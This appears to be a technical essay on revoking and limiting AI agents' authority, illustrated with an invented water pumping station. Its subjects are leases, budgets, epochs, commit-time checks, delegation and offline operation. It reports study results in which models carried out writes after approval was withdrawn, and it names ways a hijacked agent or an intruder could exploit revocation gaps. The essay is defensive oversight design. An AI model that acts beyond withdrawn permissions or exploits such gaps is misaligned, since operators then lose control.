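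Ten runs gave identical results because nothing in this scenario was random. The results match the formulas, but this is weak evidence about real systems because the simulation and the formulas share the same assumptions. For periodic checks, the match also depends on the network delay chosen. Parakhin predicts 2,400 calls using a delay of 1 tick, but the formula gives 2,800 with the 5-tick delay used for pushed events.

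If an agent with a budget of n calls has used k of them when its permission is revoked, it can make at most n − k more. It then has to ask for a new budget, and the authority refuses. A faster agent reaches the refusal sooner but gets no extra calls. Under a lease, as Parakhin points out, an agent that works ten times as fast can make ten times as many calls.

The bound requires a reliable counter outside the agent, because an agent could miscount its own calls and a thief with its token could ignore the count. If two servers accept the same permission and count separately, a budget of 10 allows 20 calls. The station's tool server already counts recent calls for the rate limit, so it is the natural place for this counter. The extra work is small, since an agent with a budget of 10 needs one renewal for every ten calls, or about one every five minutes at its full rate.

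Parakhin concludes that agents making more than about ten calls a second should not hold permissions limited only by time. The operations agent makes calls about 300 times less often than that, and the case for budgets is weaker for slow agents. In a second scenario, ten agents at a bank each had an even chance of acting in every tick. Pushed events let through an average of 14.9 calls, leases 29.9, budgets 32.3 and periodic checks 35.3.

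In a third scenario, a monitor revoked access after agents began making bursts of 12 calls per tick. Periodic checks let through 10.8 calls, budgets 16.0, pushed events 108.0 and leases 2,950.8. The lease was set to last 3,000 ticks in a simulation of 300, so it could not expire during the run, and the 184-fold difference between budgets and leases is therefore misleading.

A budget also has no time limit. If the operations agent makes one call an hour, a budget of 10 lasts ten hours, while a 30-minute lease would have ended after one call at most. The pushed event has a more serious weakness, because its bound holds only if the message arrives. It makes sense for the station to use all three. The pushed event would normally stop the agent within seconds. If the message went missing, the budget would still limit the agent to 10 calls, and the lease would end its access within half an hour.

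### Why a count of calls doesn't measure harm

Ten calls that alternate the pump between 40 and 60 percent move it by up to 200 percentage points in total and could send repeated pressure surges through the pipes, while ten calls that move it between 50 and 51 percent have almost no effect. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the most damaging calls its budget allows. Revocation also can't undo disclosure, since an agent keeps whatever it has already read.

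The station could therefore also limit the pump's total movement under each renewal. This limit works like the earlier one of 100 points per shift, except that the count restarts at each renewal. If the control centre grants 10 calls and 20 points of total movement at a time, the agent can move the pump across its range at most once after a withdrawal.

A limit on movement still doesn't account for how long the pump stays at a setting. A single call from 40 to 60 percent uses the whole allowance, and the pump may then stay at 60. At the earlier figures of 120 cubic metres an hour delivered by the pump and 50 used by the town, the tank gains 35 cubic metres during a 30-minute lease. That is harmless if the tank has room for 300 cubic metres and the controller returns to its own program when the permission ends. If the controller keeps the agent's last setting, the tank keeps filling after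 the agent has lost access. For this pump, a limit on the volume of water added during each lease would probably protect the town better than a limit on calls.

### Authority epochs

A withdrawal also has to reach every copy of the old permission. There may be copies in a token, in a decision cached by the tool server, and in a request waiting in a queue. Saltzer and Schroeder noted this difficulty with cached decisions in 1975. An authority epoch, a version number that rises whenever an agent's authority changes, lets a server recognise all such copies without a list of them. Every permission carries the number that was current when it was issued.

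Suppose the operations agent's authority is at epoch 7, with a speed range of 40 to 60 percent. Because of a worn bearing, the control centre narrows the range to 45 to 55 percent and raises the epoch to 8. If the agent now requests 58 percent with a permission from epoch 7, the tool server refuses because the epochs differ, even though the permission has a valid signature and hasn't expired. It also refuses a request for 50 percent under the old permission, although both ranges include that speed. The agent has to obtain a new permission under epoch 8.

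The epoch rises whenever an agent's authority widens or narrows, so a higher number doesn't indicate how much the agent may do. In Shajari's prototype, one epoch covers everything an agent may do. If the station copied that design and the control centre changed which measurements the operations agent may read, the agent's speed permission would also become out of date. An agent that makes two calls a minute would need one extra renewal.

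The tool server also needs the current epoch number, which the control centre has to deliver by one of the methods already described. If the server still has epoch 7 stored as current, it will accept the old permission. Shajari recommends that a server relying on a stored epoch set a maximum age for it, and refuse consequential calls or seek fresh authorization once the stored value exceeds that age.

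### Authority that depends on current evidence

Epochs record changes to an agent's authority but don't determine when it should change. Shajari proposes continuous reauthorisation, in which software recalculates an agent's authority whenever a relevant fact changes. A person sets a ceiling that the recalculation cannot exceed, and within it the agent gets only as much authority as the current evidence supports.

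Valid test evidence can stop applying when conditions change. Suppose engineers tested the operations agent with a working level gauge and found that it chose sensible speeds. If the gauge fails, their report is still genuine, but it no longer describes the conditions in which the agent is working. The software would withdraw permission to set the speed, raise the epoch and leave the agent its read access. After the repair, it could restore the range of 40 to 60 percent under another new epoch, still with no change to the policy or the agent.

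Shajari tested this with software that governed a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. In normal market conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market moved outside the conditions covered by the agent's evaluation, the software removed live trading and limited the agent to proposing simulated orders of up to $1,000. The epoch rose from 1 to 2, then to 3 when normal conditions returned and the agent regained its authority. Once the epoch had changed, an order authorized under epoch 1 failed before it reached the broker. Changing a dashboard's colour theme did not affect the agent's authority, as intended.

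The evidence doesn't determine how much authority to leave the agent. In another test with the same facts, a cautious policy ended live trading, while a more tolerant one kept it with a limit of $5,000. A plant's engineers would have to make a similar choice for every condition they listed, and they would have to list the right conditions, because the prototype responds only to dependencies that someone has declared. Shajari also notes that an agent able to recognise a test may behave differently in operation, so even current and applicable evidence can overstate how well it will behave.

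These were scripted tests of a prototype, and none involved industrial equipment. They suggest the calculation itself need not cause much delay. In a separate benchmark that excluded the network and evidence gathering, recalculating an agent's authority took 3.6 microseconds on average and comparing two epochs took 0.08.

Noticing the change is likely to take far longer than delivering the withdrawal order. Shajari points out that an agent keeps its old authority until the system observes the change and takes it into account. Suppose the operations agent starts alternating between two speeds at 14:00, a monitor takes ten minutes to recognise the pattern, and an operator takes another five to confirm it. The agent can make 30 calls before the operator orders the withdrawal. If the order then takes 5 seconds to reach the station, the agent can make at most two more calls, and Parakhin's bound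 for pushed events covers only those two.

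## Does withdrawing a permission stop work already under way?

Withdrawing a permission makes the tool server refuse the agent's next call, but the server may already have accepted an earlier one. For example, the operations agent might ask for 60 percent while the gateway in front of the pump's controller is restarting.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:59:50 | The tool server checks the call, allows it and queues the command until the gateway is back |
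| 14:00:00 | An operator orders the withdrawal, and the control centre revokes the agent's token |
| 14:00:05 | The news reaches the tool server, which would now refuse any new call |
| 14:00:06 | The agent's process exits |
| 14:00:30 | The gateway is running again, and the tool server sends the queued command |
| 14:00:31 | The gateway finds a permitted register and value, and the pump speeds up to 60 percent |

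The pump changed speed half a minute after the order to withdraw the agent's permission, even though the operator can confirm that the token is invalid and the agent is no longer running. The gateway couldn't have blocked the command by checking the token, because a Modbus request contains a register and a value but no token.

Asking the tool server to cancel the call might not have helped either. Under *Tasks*, a draft Model Context Protocol extension for long-running calls, a server must acknowledge a cancellation but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, so it may never receive the outcome. For ordinary calls, the protocol lets a server ignore a cancellation if the request can't be cancelled. These rules are reasonable because a server can't recall a command it has already sent, but they make an acknowledgement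 poor evidence that the work has stopped.

The frameworks that developers use to build agents have similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* used small programs, with no language model, to test the approval, cancellation and timeout controls of six widely used frameworks. In all six, a tool's action could take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation. The result often depended on details that an operator can't see, such as whether the tool ran in a separate thread. In the five frameworks that can ask for approval before an action, other actions in the same step went ahead while approval was pending. Two frameworks also repeated a completed action when the run resumed. This is harmless for a command such as "set the speed to 55 percent", but repeating "raise the speed by five points" would raise the speed twice.

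### Closing every route

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a protocol for establishing that a withdrawn authority can't cause anything more. At the station, it would work like this:

1. The control centre raises the agent's authority epoch from 7 to 8 in a permanent record. The same entry fixes a list of the places where work under epoch 7 might remain, such as queues, scheduled jobs and the channels between machines.
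2. The issuer of permissions stops granting, delegating or widening anything under epoch 7. Commands already in a queue are unaffected.
3. Each device or service that can produce an effect installs a barrier, after which it refuses everything under epoch 7. It issues a receipt for any outstanding command that it accepted before the barrier.
4. A coordinator accounts for every message in transit. Each message has a unique identifier and must end in one of three ways: a recipient on the list accepts it, a barrier rejects it, or it expires.
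5. A verifier combines the reports and answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown". (Zhu and Wang's terms are quiescent, not quiescent and indeterminate.)

The fourth step is necessary because the tool server and the gateway can both correctly report empty queues while a command is still in transit between them. Comparing message counts isn't enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

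The protocol never changes "unknown" to "stopped" only because time has passed. If a device can't report its state, install a barrier or enforce an expiry time, the correct status is "unknown". Old controllers probably can't do any of these, so the barrier has to go in the gateway in front of them. The station's gateway can't read epochs, but it can refuse all writes to the operations agent's register and leave the operators' register open. It would have to keep this block through a restart, or the command in the example would still get through.

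Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 scripted cases. The tests ran on one computer with no live provider, and the "effects" were inert records. Seven cases compared what happened to an action that a worker had scheduled before the shutdown began:

| Response | Cases | Scheduled action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation, which the worker acknowledged | 2 | Accepted |
| Epoch retired, no barrier | 1 | Accepted |
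| Epoch retired and barrier installed | 2 | Rejected |
| The same, with a restart or a process holding out-of-date records | 2 | Rejected |

The other ten cases included missing evidence and messages in transit. All 17 outcomes were as expected, and the comparison makes it fairly clear that the barrier is what stops a late action. A separately written checker agreed on all 17. It also rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified and resealed so that their checksums matched. These records test the checker more than the protocol, because they were false accounts of a run rather than faults in a running system. The broader guarantee comes from a proof, which assumes that the list in the first step is complete and that every barrier works.

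A correct report of "stopped" means only that nothing more can be done under the withdrawn permission. Earlier effects aren't reversed, and machinery may still be moving.

### Checking at the moment of the write

A system can also check authority again at the last moment when it can still withhold an action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorization. The check and the write form one indivisible step, so that nothing can change between them. The action goes ahead only if at least one complete justification meets five conditions:

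- the permission is still in force;
- the facts it relied on still hold;
- any steps that had to come first are complete;
- the request is exactly the one that the permission covers;
- nobody has cancelled the branch of work that produced it.

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose a supervisor approves a speed of 60 percent when the tank is 40 percent full. The tank rises to 70 percent, and a second supervisor approves the same speed for that level, then withdraws the approval. A program that checks separately for a live approval and a current tank level will find the approval from the first supervisor and the level from the second, even though no live approval covers a tank that is 70 percent full.

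Similar faults have occurred in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, about three coding and personal agents. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a change, for instance when someone rewrote a script that a user had already approved. Thirteen of the advisories concerned one product, so the collection doesn't indicate how common the problem is.

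Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice that their authority had changed. Five models were given 18 office-style tasks and told to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something the approval depended on. The table shows the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorized action, using a service that did not check authorization itself.

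| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests.) A notice helped every model, but the status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Qwen never used it. Notices have to arrive in time, and 12 of Qwen's 15 failures in the notice runs happened because it sent the write before a notice could reach it.

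An agent cannot reconsider a command that is already waiting to run. In tests with LangChain, a popular agent framework, the owner changed something after the model had requested a write, and the framework carried out the write without consulting the model again. All 28 such writes went through without authority, but none did when commit-time checks were used.

Checking shortly before the write isn't enough. In 300 further runs, one service held the approvals and another held the records that the agent wanted to change. When the owner withdrew an approval after the last check, the write went through in every run under four of the five set-ups, including two that had rechecked the approval. The fifth used a reservation, which is a permission for one exact action that works once and soon expires. The approval service issues the reservation, and the service that performs the write uses it up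 in the same step. If a reservation lasts τ seconds and each clock is within ε seconds of a common time, then:

longest time from issue to write = τ + 2ε

With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, the limit is 12 seconds. In the station's example, 40 seconds passed between the tool server's check and the queued command, so the reservation would have expired. But like a lease, a reservation stays valid after a withdrawal until it expires, so its lifetime should be short. Compared with a simpler authorizer that used the same kind of reservation, the full evidence check added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds, so speed isn't an obstacle.

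These experiments changed tickets, files and code, which a database can update in the same step as the permission check. A pump can't take part in a database transaction, so a small gap remains between the tool server's check and the controller's response. At two calls a minute, the station hardly needs a queue. To avoid a long gap, the tool server could reject a speed change whenever the gateway isn't ready and let the agent try again if it still has permission.

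### Agents with authority from more than one source

In larger plants, an agent may start helper agents and pass them some of its access. Suppose the observer and operations agents each let a forecasting helper read the flow, and the helper passes that access to a charting agent. If an operator withdraws only the grant made by the operations agent, should the forecasting helper stop?

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, answer this by drawing a graph with an arrow for each grant. They assume that an agent keeps its access as long as one unbroken chain of grants leads to it from an original authority. If G is the graph, e is the withdrawn grant and reach(G) is the set of agents with such a chain, then:

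agents that lose access = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

No agent loses access here, because the helper still has its grant from the observer agent. A simpler method that cuts off every agent below the withdrawn grant would stop the helper and the charting agent without good reason. One that follows grants only within a single organisation may let a contractor's agent further down a chain keep access it should have lost.

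Liu and colleagues replayed withdrawals on records from 500 runs of agent workflows. In 320 of these withdrawals, the affected agent had another source of authority. VERA preserved its access every time, while the family-tree method removed it every time. The method confined to one organisation missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss crossed a boundary. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice.

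If an operator withdraws both of the helper's grants at once during an incident, but the software evaluates the withdrawals one at a time, each check will count the other grant as still valid and the helper will keep its access. The software has to remove all the withdrawn grants before it recalculates. In randomly generated graphs, evaluating withdrawals one at a time missed at least one agent that should have lost access in about 21 percent of cases.

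Checking for one surviving chain is a sensible test for reading the flow but a poor one for setting the pump's speed, which the role, the person and the task must all allow. Losing any one of these permissions should end the access. VERA doesn't cover permissions that need several approvals together. Zhu and Wang cover both these and permissions that need only one chain, and they add a useful restriction. Work that began under a withdrawn grant can continue under another grant only after the system moves it there, and only for the same remaining action.

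Withdrawing one agent's authority also doesn't stop other agents from acting on its earlier output. If the maintenance agent has passed on a false note about a bearing, the operations agent may act on it later under its own valid permission. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this kind of fault in a smart-home service, where a planner gave a corrupted schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp. By the time an alert arrived, the assistant had typically carried out seven wrong commands, and 13 more were still to come.

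Blocking the planner's output at that point prevented none of the 13 lamp commands. Blocking every device prevented them all but also stopped an unrelated automation program. Airlock records what each agent has read, so it could block the lamp commands and leave the other program running. Emptying the queues would have prevented very little. In the researchers' seven other workflows, agents had issued only one of 76 preventable actions when the alert arrived.

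### When stopping is more dangerous than finishing

Blocking a late command is usually right for a single speed change. But blocking the remaining steps of a sequence can leave equipment in a worse state than at either the beginning or the end. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, notes that a walking robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride, and cutting a machine's power may release a load it is holding. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) raises the choice between aborting at once and finishing the current step, but the right choice depends on the equipment.

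Suppose the station gets a second pump, pump 3, and the operations agent's role now includes changing over from pump 2. The sequence has four steps:

1. Start pump 3 with its outlet valve closed.
2. Open pump 3's valve over 60 seconds.
3. Close pump 2's valve over 60 seconds.
4. Stop pump 2.

The valves move slowly to avoid pressure surges. But a pump running against a closed valve heats the water inside the pump. This example assumes the pumps can tolerate that for three minutes. The comparison below is based on engineering reasoning, since there seems to be no published test of an AI agent losing its permission during such a sequence.

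| Withdrawal arrives | Stop immediately | Finish the current step | Hand over to the controller's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after step 1 | Pump 3 overheats after three minutes | No step is in progress, so pump 3 overheats | Stops pump 3; pump 2 keeps supplying the town |
| Halfway through step 2 | Both pumps run, with pump 3's valve half open | Both pumps run with open valves, and pressure may rise further | Closes pump 3's valve slowly, then stops pump 3 |
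| Halfway through step 3 | Both pumps run, with pump 2's valve half closed | Pump 2 runs against a closed valve and overheats | Finishes closing the valve, then stops pump 2 |

"Stop immediately" here means the equipment gets no further commands and holds its position. Cutting power to both pumps, as the safety system would at dangerous pressure, is a different kind of stop and could itself cause a surge.

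Finishing the current step works only if the step ends in a state that the station can safely hold. Steps 1 and 3 don't, because each leaves a pump running against a closed valve. Engineers could treat steps 1 and 2 as one unit and steps 3 and 4 as another. The first unit would end with both pumps supplying the town, which is acceptable for a while if the pipes can take the pressure and the tank has room.

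If operators withdrew the permission because they no longer trust the agent, the agent shouldn't finish the unit. The tool server could finish it under a permission like Santos-Grueiro's reservation, for example to open pump 3's valve once, before 14:02. The server would need this permission in advance, with the process engineer's approval.

Handover to conventional control looks like the best default for this sequence, because engineers can test a fixed program from every starting point and the program doesn't depend on the agent's explanation of what it was doing. *From Detection to Action* (2026) applies language-model agents to faults in process plants, and they are likewise not meant to replace the ordinary control system. They propose actions that lead the plant back to an acceptable state, along paths through a model of its possible states.

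The handover must also happen quickly enough. *Physical AI* notes that if a handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin, the machine needs a safe way to wait. If an operator takes ten minutes to respond and a pump overheats in three, the controller has to take over until the operator can. The controller also needs its own sensors for the valves' positions, because the agent's last report may be wrong.

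The simplest design is to put the whole sequence in the controller and give the agent one tool that requests a changeover. Withdrawing the permission then prevents the agent from requesting another changeover, while the controller finishes or reverses the current one. The agent loses some flexibility, since it can choose only when to change over. That is probably a good trade, because engineers already know how to program the order of the steps.

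Changes the agent has already made may also need to be reversed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns that job to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which here is the company that operates the station.

If the control centre later restores the agent's permission, the agent shouldn't simply resume its old plan, because the rest of the task may no longer make sense even if the equipment has returned to a safe state. The agent also needs an accurate account of what happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends separate messages for an action that didn't run and one that didn't finish. It also describes a fault in which a stop closed a pending approval request and the model received the message "denied, do not retry", although nobody had refused anything. After an interrupted changeover, the agent should read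 the state of both pumps and both valves before it requests anything. If the controller has reversed the sequence, pump 2 is supplying the town again, and an agent that treats the changeover as complete might request that pump 2 be shut down.

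## What happens to permissions when the site is cut off?

An order to stop an agent works only if it reaches the equipment that enforces it. When the pumping station's radio fails, an operator at the control centre can still revoke the operations agent's permission and raise its authority epoch, but the station doesn't receive the change. The agents and their tool server keep running, and the station has to accept or refuse their calls by itself, which no software can do correctly in every case.

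### Why the station can't be right in every case

Suppose the radio fails at 02:00 on both Monday and Tuesday, and the operations agent requests 55 percent at 02:15 each night. The control centre leaves the agent's permission in place on Monday but revokes it at 02:10 on Tuesday.

1. The station's decision point can use only what it holds: its stored policy, the agent's credential, its clock, local readings and the messages it has received.
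2. Nothing that the control centre sends after 02:00 arrives.
3. Everything else at the station is the same on both nights.
4. At 02:15, the decision point therefore has the same information on Monday and Tuesday.
5. The same information leads to the same decision.
6. If the decision is to allow the call, the station carries out a revoked permission on Tuesday. If it is to refuse, the station blocks a valid one on Monday.

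While a site is cut off, its decision point can't learn of new revocations, so no rule can honour every valid permission and refuse every revoked one. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a decision point that allows 70 percent of calls while a permission is valid will still allow 70 percent after it has been revoked.

*Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proves a more general result about data that several computers share. It defines a system as consistent if a read that starts after a write has finished always returns the new value or a later one, and as available if every request to a working computer gets a response. If the network can lose messages, no system can guarantee both. The proof splits the network in two, completes a write on one side and then starts a read on the other. The reading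 side has received nothing from the writing side, so it returns the old value, as it would if there had been no write.

At the station, the revocation is a write, and each permission check is a read. The station could stay consistent by leaving checks unanswered until the radio returned, but for a pump, a six-hour wait has the same effect as a refusal.

Gilbert and Lynch also proved that clocks don't remove the problem. A station with a clock can detect that a reply is overdue and infer that the link is down, but it can't determine what the control centre has done in the meantime. Detecting the outage is still useful because the station can then switch to stricter rules that engineers prepared in advance.

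The third premise is the weakest. If the agent has started switching between 40 and 60 percent every thirty seconds, the station's own monitor or a person there can detect that and withdraw access. Local revocation still works during a partition because the order doesn't have to cross the broken link. The argument applies when the reason for revoking is known only elsewhere, for example because the same model has misbehaved at another station.

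An outward-only link has the same effect even when it is working, because a data diode that carries the station's readings out also blocks revocations from coming in. CISA and its co-authors describe traffic across OT boundaries as primarily outward, so such links may be common. The diode would also block renewals, so an authority inside the site would have to issue the agents' leases.

### Tests of gateways that miss the message

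Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation reaches a relay but not the tool gateways behind it. They set up eight gateways on cloud servers and two relay programs, each of which passed revocations to four of the gateways. In the fault test, both relays received, stored and acknowledged the revocation, but the researchers blocked one relay's connection to its gateways.

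Those four gateways still held the old permission. Of the 225 calls, 112 reached them, and they accepted all 112. Every accepted call changed a file or a database. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and again on a second set of servers. After the researchers restored the connection, no calls got through. The share of 112 in 225 follows from the layout and doesn't indicate how often such faults occur.

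The sender received an acknowledgement for every message, so a control centre in its position could have reported the revocation as complete. A similar fault could arise at the station if the computer at the radio mast acknowledged messages on behalf of the tool server behind it. Liu and colleagues recommend counting a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and separate records show no later effects.

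Their gateways kept an old permission when they heard nothing. A system can also treat silence as a withdrawal. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, does this with heartbeats, which are short signed messages that a supervising program sends out at regular intervals. An agent has to attach a recent heartbeat to each call, and the enforcement point checks its age against a local clock. To stop the agent, the supervising program just stops sending. The longest time the agent can continue is:

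maximum age of a heartbeat + interval between heartbeats + clock difference

With a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, this comes to 40 seconds plus any clock difference. The longest delay measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over ordinary access tokens. This gain comes from the shorter lifetime, since the tokens used for comparison last an hour, and 3,600 seconds divided by 40 is 90.

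Occasional lost heartbeats on the radio link do little harm. In a simulation that dropped 10 percent of heartbeats, the enforcement point wrongly refused 0.15 percent of attempts. In a long outage, however, every agent loses access, including those in good standing, because the enforcement point can't distinguish a partition from a revocation. If the control centre sent the heartbeats, the operations agent would lose access about 40 seconds into a six-hour outage and stay without it for the rest. If a program at the station sent them, the agent could keep working, but the control centre could not stop that program. Deochake ran these tests on a single workstation and, for the AI agents, in a sandbox with software-engineering tasks, so they are weak evidence of how often a plant's radio would cause false refusals.

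### Six hours without the radio

The choice of permission determines which mistake the station makes and how long the mistake lasts. In the table, the radio fails for six hours just after the station has renewed the operations agent's permission. In the last column, the control centre also revokes the permission a moment later.

| Permission | Access for an agent in good standing | Most calls by a revoked agent |
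|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, 40-second limit | 40 seconds | 2 |
| 30-minute lease | 30 minutes | 60 |
| 6.5-hour lease | The whole outage | 720 |
| Budget of 10 calls, no time limit | 10 calls, which may last 5 minutes or the whole outage | 10 |
| 6.5-hour lease, one call in any 30 minutes | The whole outage, at a much lower rate | 12 |

In a six-hour outage, an agent with the 30-minute lease is without access for at least five and a half hours, and longer if the radio fails when the lease has only a few minutes left. For the same reason, a six-hour lease may not cover the whole outage. If the station renews every half hour, the lease has to last 6.5 hours so that at least six always remain.

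At its full rate, the agent uses up a budget of 10 calls in five minutes and then has to wait for the radio. An agent that changes the speed once an hour would have four calls left when the outage ends. An agent therefore benefits from saving its calls, but a language model may lack information about how long the outage will last, and a hijacked one can use up the budget at once.

The last row spreads a similar number of calls over the whole outage. This seems the best compromise for this pump, because the water level changes over hours and the agent rarely needs to act twice in half an hour. The controller still needs its full-tank rule, however, because the effect of each call isn't limited. Using the earlier tank figures and assuming that flow rises in proportion to speed, a single call for 55 percent (110 cubic metres an hour) would overflow the tank after five hours.

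Planned outages are easier to handle because staff can choose the agent's permissions while the link still works. Deochake suggests issuing heartbeats in advance, but recommends covering only a small multiple of a heartbeat's maximum age, which means minutes if that age is 30 seconds. A six-hour supply of heartbeats would have the same weakness as a six-hour lease.

### A decision point that works alone

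To make any of these decisions offline, the station needs its own decision point and its own copy of everything the decision point uses. The control centre can send these as a policy bundle, a single signed file. This invented one is for the pumping station:

```
station:               station-1
bundle version:        42
issued:                1 December, 13:00
expires:               8 December, 13:00
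policy:                the station's Cedar rules
roles:                 station1-ops = operations
                       station1-maint = maintenance
                       station1-obs = observer
minimum epoch:         station1-ops = 8
withdrawn certificates: 3 serial numbers
control centre silent: speed 45 to 55, one call in 30 minutes
after expiry:          read measurements only
```

One signature covers the whole bundle, so an attacker can't combine new roles with old rules. The second-last line contains the stricter rules for an outage. Because these rules are part of the bundle, the plant's review board can approve them well before an outage. The station's name prevents anyone from loading a more permissive bundle that the control centre signed for a different site.

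When the operations agent asks for 55 percent during an outage, the station works through the following steps.

1. It checks that the bundle is still in force and that the agent's certificate isn't on the list of withdrawn ones.
2. It checks that the agent's permission has at least the minimum epoch, and that its lease and any budget still have something left.
3. It evaluates the policy with facts that it can obtain locally, such as the tank's level and the time of the last call.
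4. It records the call and reduces the budget, then sends the command to the controller.

The order in the last step protects the count if the computer crashes. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a local gate that marks a single-use approval as spent, updates any quota and writes a receipt in one database transaction, so a crash can't leave the records half changed. If the station's computer crashed just after such a transaction, the agent would lose one call that never reached the pump, which is safer than letting it make an extra one.

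Wang also points out two limits of local checks. A permission can match the stored policy even when both are out of date. And if two sites keep separate databases, each can accept a copy of the same single-use approval. The station can prevent this reuse by accepting only permissions that name it, but it can't detect locally that its whole bundle is out of date.

The list of withdrawn certificates is a small certificate revocation list. An issuer signs such a list at intervals and states when the next one is due. The station can check a stored copy without a connection, so it can still enforce the revocations on that list during an outage, but it misses any made after the radio failed. When the next list is overdue, the station again has to choose between trusting old information and refusing everyone. For the agents themselves, a single number, the minimum epoch, serves the same purpose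 as the list.

The version number normally stops an intruder from reinstalling an older, more permissive bundle. But if the station stores its highest version number on the same disk as the bundle, the intruder can roll back both by restoring an old copy of the whole disk. A hardware counter that can only increase prevents this. The OpenID Foundation cites two large-scale precedents, Windows and the software that checks a PC's start-up files, which both use tamper-resistant locks to block a return to older versions.

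Blocking a new bundle is easier than replacing it with an old one, since an intruder only has to jam the radio. The station can't detect this from the version number, because 42 is still the highest it has received. The expiry date limits how long jamming can keep the old bundle in use. But a long outage will also eventually end the agents' access to the pump, so the controller and the operators' local screen mustn't depend on the same bundle. CISA and its co-authors similarly note that expired certificates won't halt operations if a plant signs its messages but leaves them unencrypted.

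### Narrowing a credential without contacting its issuer

Agents at a cut-off station may need to pass some of their access to each other. Suppose the operations agent starts a helper to manage the morning peak and wants to limit the helper to 45 to 55 percent. With an ordinary token, only the issuer at the control centre can make a narrower version, but Macaroons and Biscuit tokens let the holder make one.

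A macaroon is a token with a list of conditions and a code that protects them. Software computes the code with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with some text and can't feasibly be reversed. If K is the issuer's secret key:

c₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)

c₁ = HMAC(c₀, "speed from 40 to 60")

c₂ = HMAC(c₁, "speed from 45 to 55")

The operations agent holds the first condition and c₁. It adds the narrower condition, computes c₂ and gives the helper both conditions and c₂, but not c₁. The helper could add a third condition, but it can't remove the second one because it can't compute c₁ from c₂. The tool server, which holds K, recomputes the chain and checks that the call meets every condition.

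The tool server's copy of K is the main weakness. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) notes that every computer that can check a macaroon can also forge one. If someone broke into the station's tool server, they could create permissions for any other site that used the same key, so each station would need its own key. *Vouchsafe* (2026) adds that some macaroon conditions may need an online check, which would fail during an outage. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a macaroon's time limit typically applies to the whole credential. If the operations agent used one macaroon both for reading measurements and for setting the speed, it would lose both permissions at once, so it should have a separate macaroon for each.

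Biscuit tokens don't need a shared secret. Each holder adds a signed block with further conditions, and the tool server checks the signatures with public keys, which can't be used to create new permissions. The conditions are written in a form of Datalog, the rule language that FORGE also uses. Prakash built an identity system for agents on Biscuit and tried 100 times to widen a token's permissions beyond what its earlier blocks allowed, but the software rejected every attempt. Checking a token that had passed through five agents took less than a millisecond.

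Biscuit is the safer choice for a station whose tool server is exposed to attack, but neither format counts calls. In Prakash's system, a token can state a spending limit, but each check uses only that limit, not what the agent has already spent. The station would have to keep that count.

Narrowing access also does not revoke it. The operations agent can give its helper less access, but it keeps its own original token, and nobody can make a hijacked agent discard that token. Prakash's system relies mainly on tokens that last less than an hour. In a six-hour outage, the station's agents would be without access for more than five hours unless the site could issue new tokens.

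A local issuer is one way around this. The control centre could grant the station a 6.5-hour permission, and the station could use the issuer to give its agents five-minute permissions within those limits. The control centre still couldn't withdraw the station's permission during the outage, but anyone at the station could stop an agent within five minutes by setting the local issuer not to renew that agent's permission.

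### Keeping track of time

Leases and expiry dates depend on the accuracy of the station's clock, but ordinary drift is rarely a problem. Deochake gives a typical error of 20 parts per million for a quartz clock. That is about 1.7 seconds a day, or less than half a second over a six-hour outage.

Larger errors in the station's clock change how long leases last. A fast clock ends them early, so the agent loses access it should still have, while a slow clock makes them last too long. In Deochake's tests, a clock that was 30 seconds slow extended an agent's access after revocation from 40 to 70 seconds. At the pumping station, an intruder who set the clock back by five hours could keep a 30-minute lease valid for five and a half hours.

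The station can guard against clock changes by measuring elapsed time instead of relying on the displayed time. When it receives a lease, it starts a timer that software can't set back, and it ends the lease when the timer reaches 30 minutes. Restarts are harder to handle because the timer may begin again from zero and the station may have no record of how long the power was off. Unless it has a trusted battery-powered clock, it should treat every lease as expired after a restart. A brief power cut during a network outage would then end the agent's access to the pump for the rest of the outage, which is acceptable only if the controller can operate without the agent.

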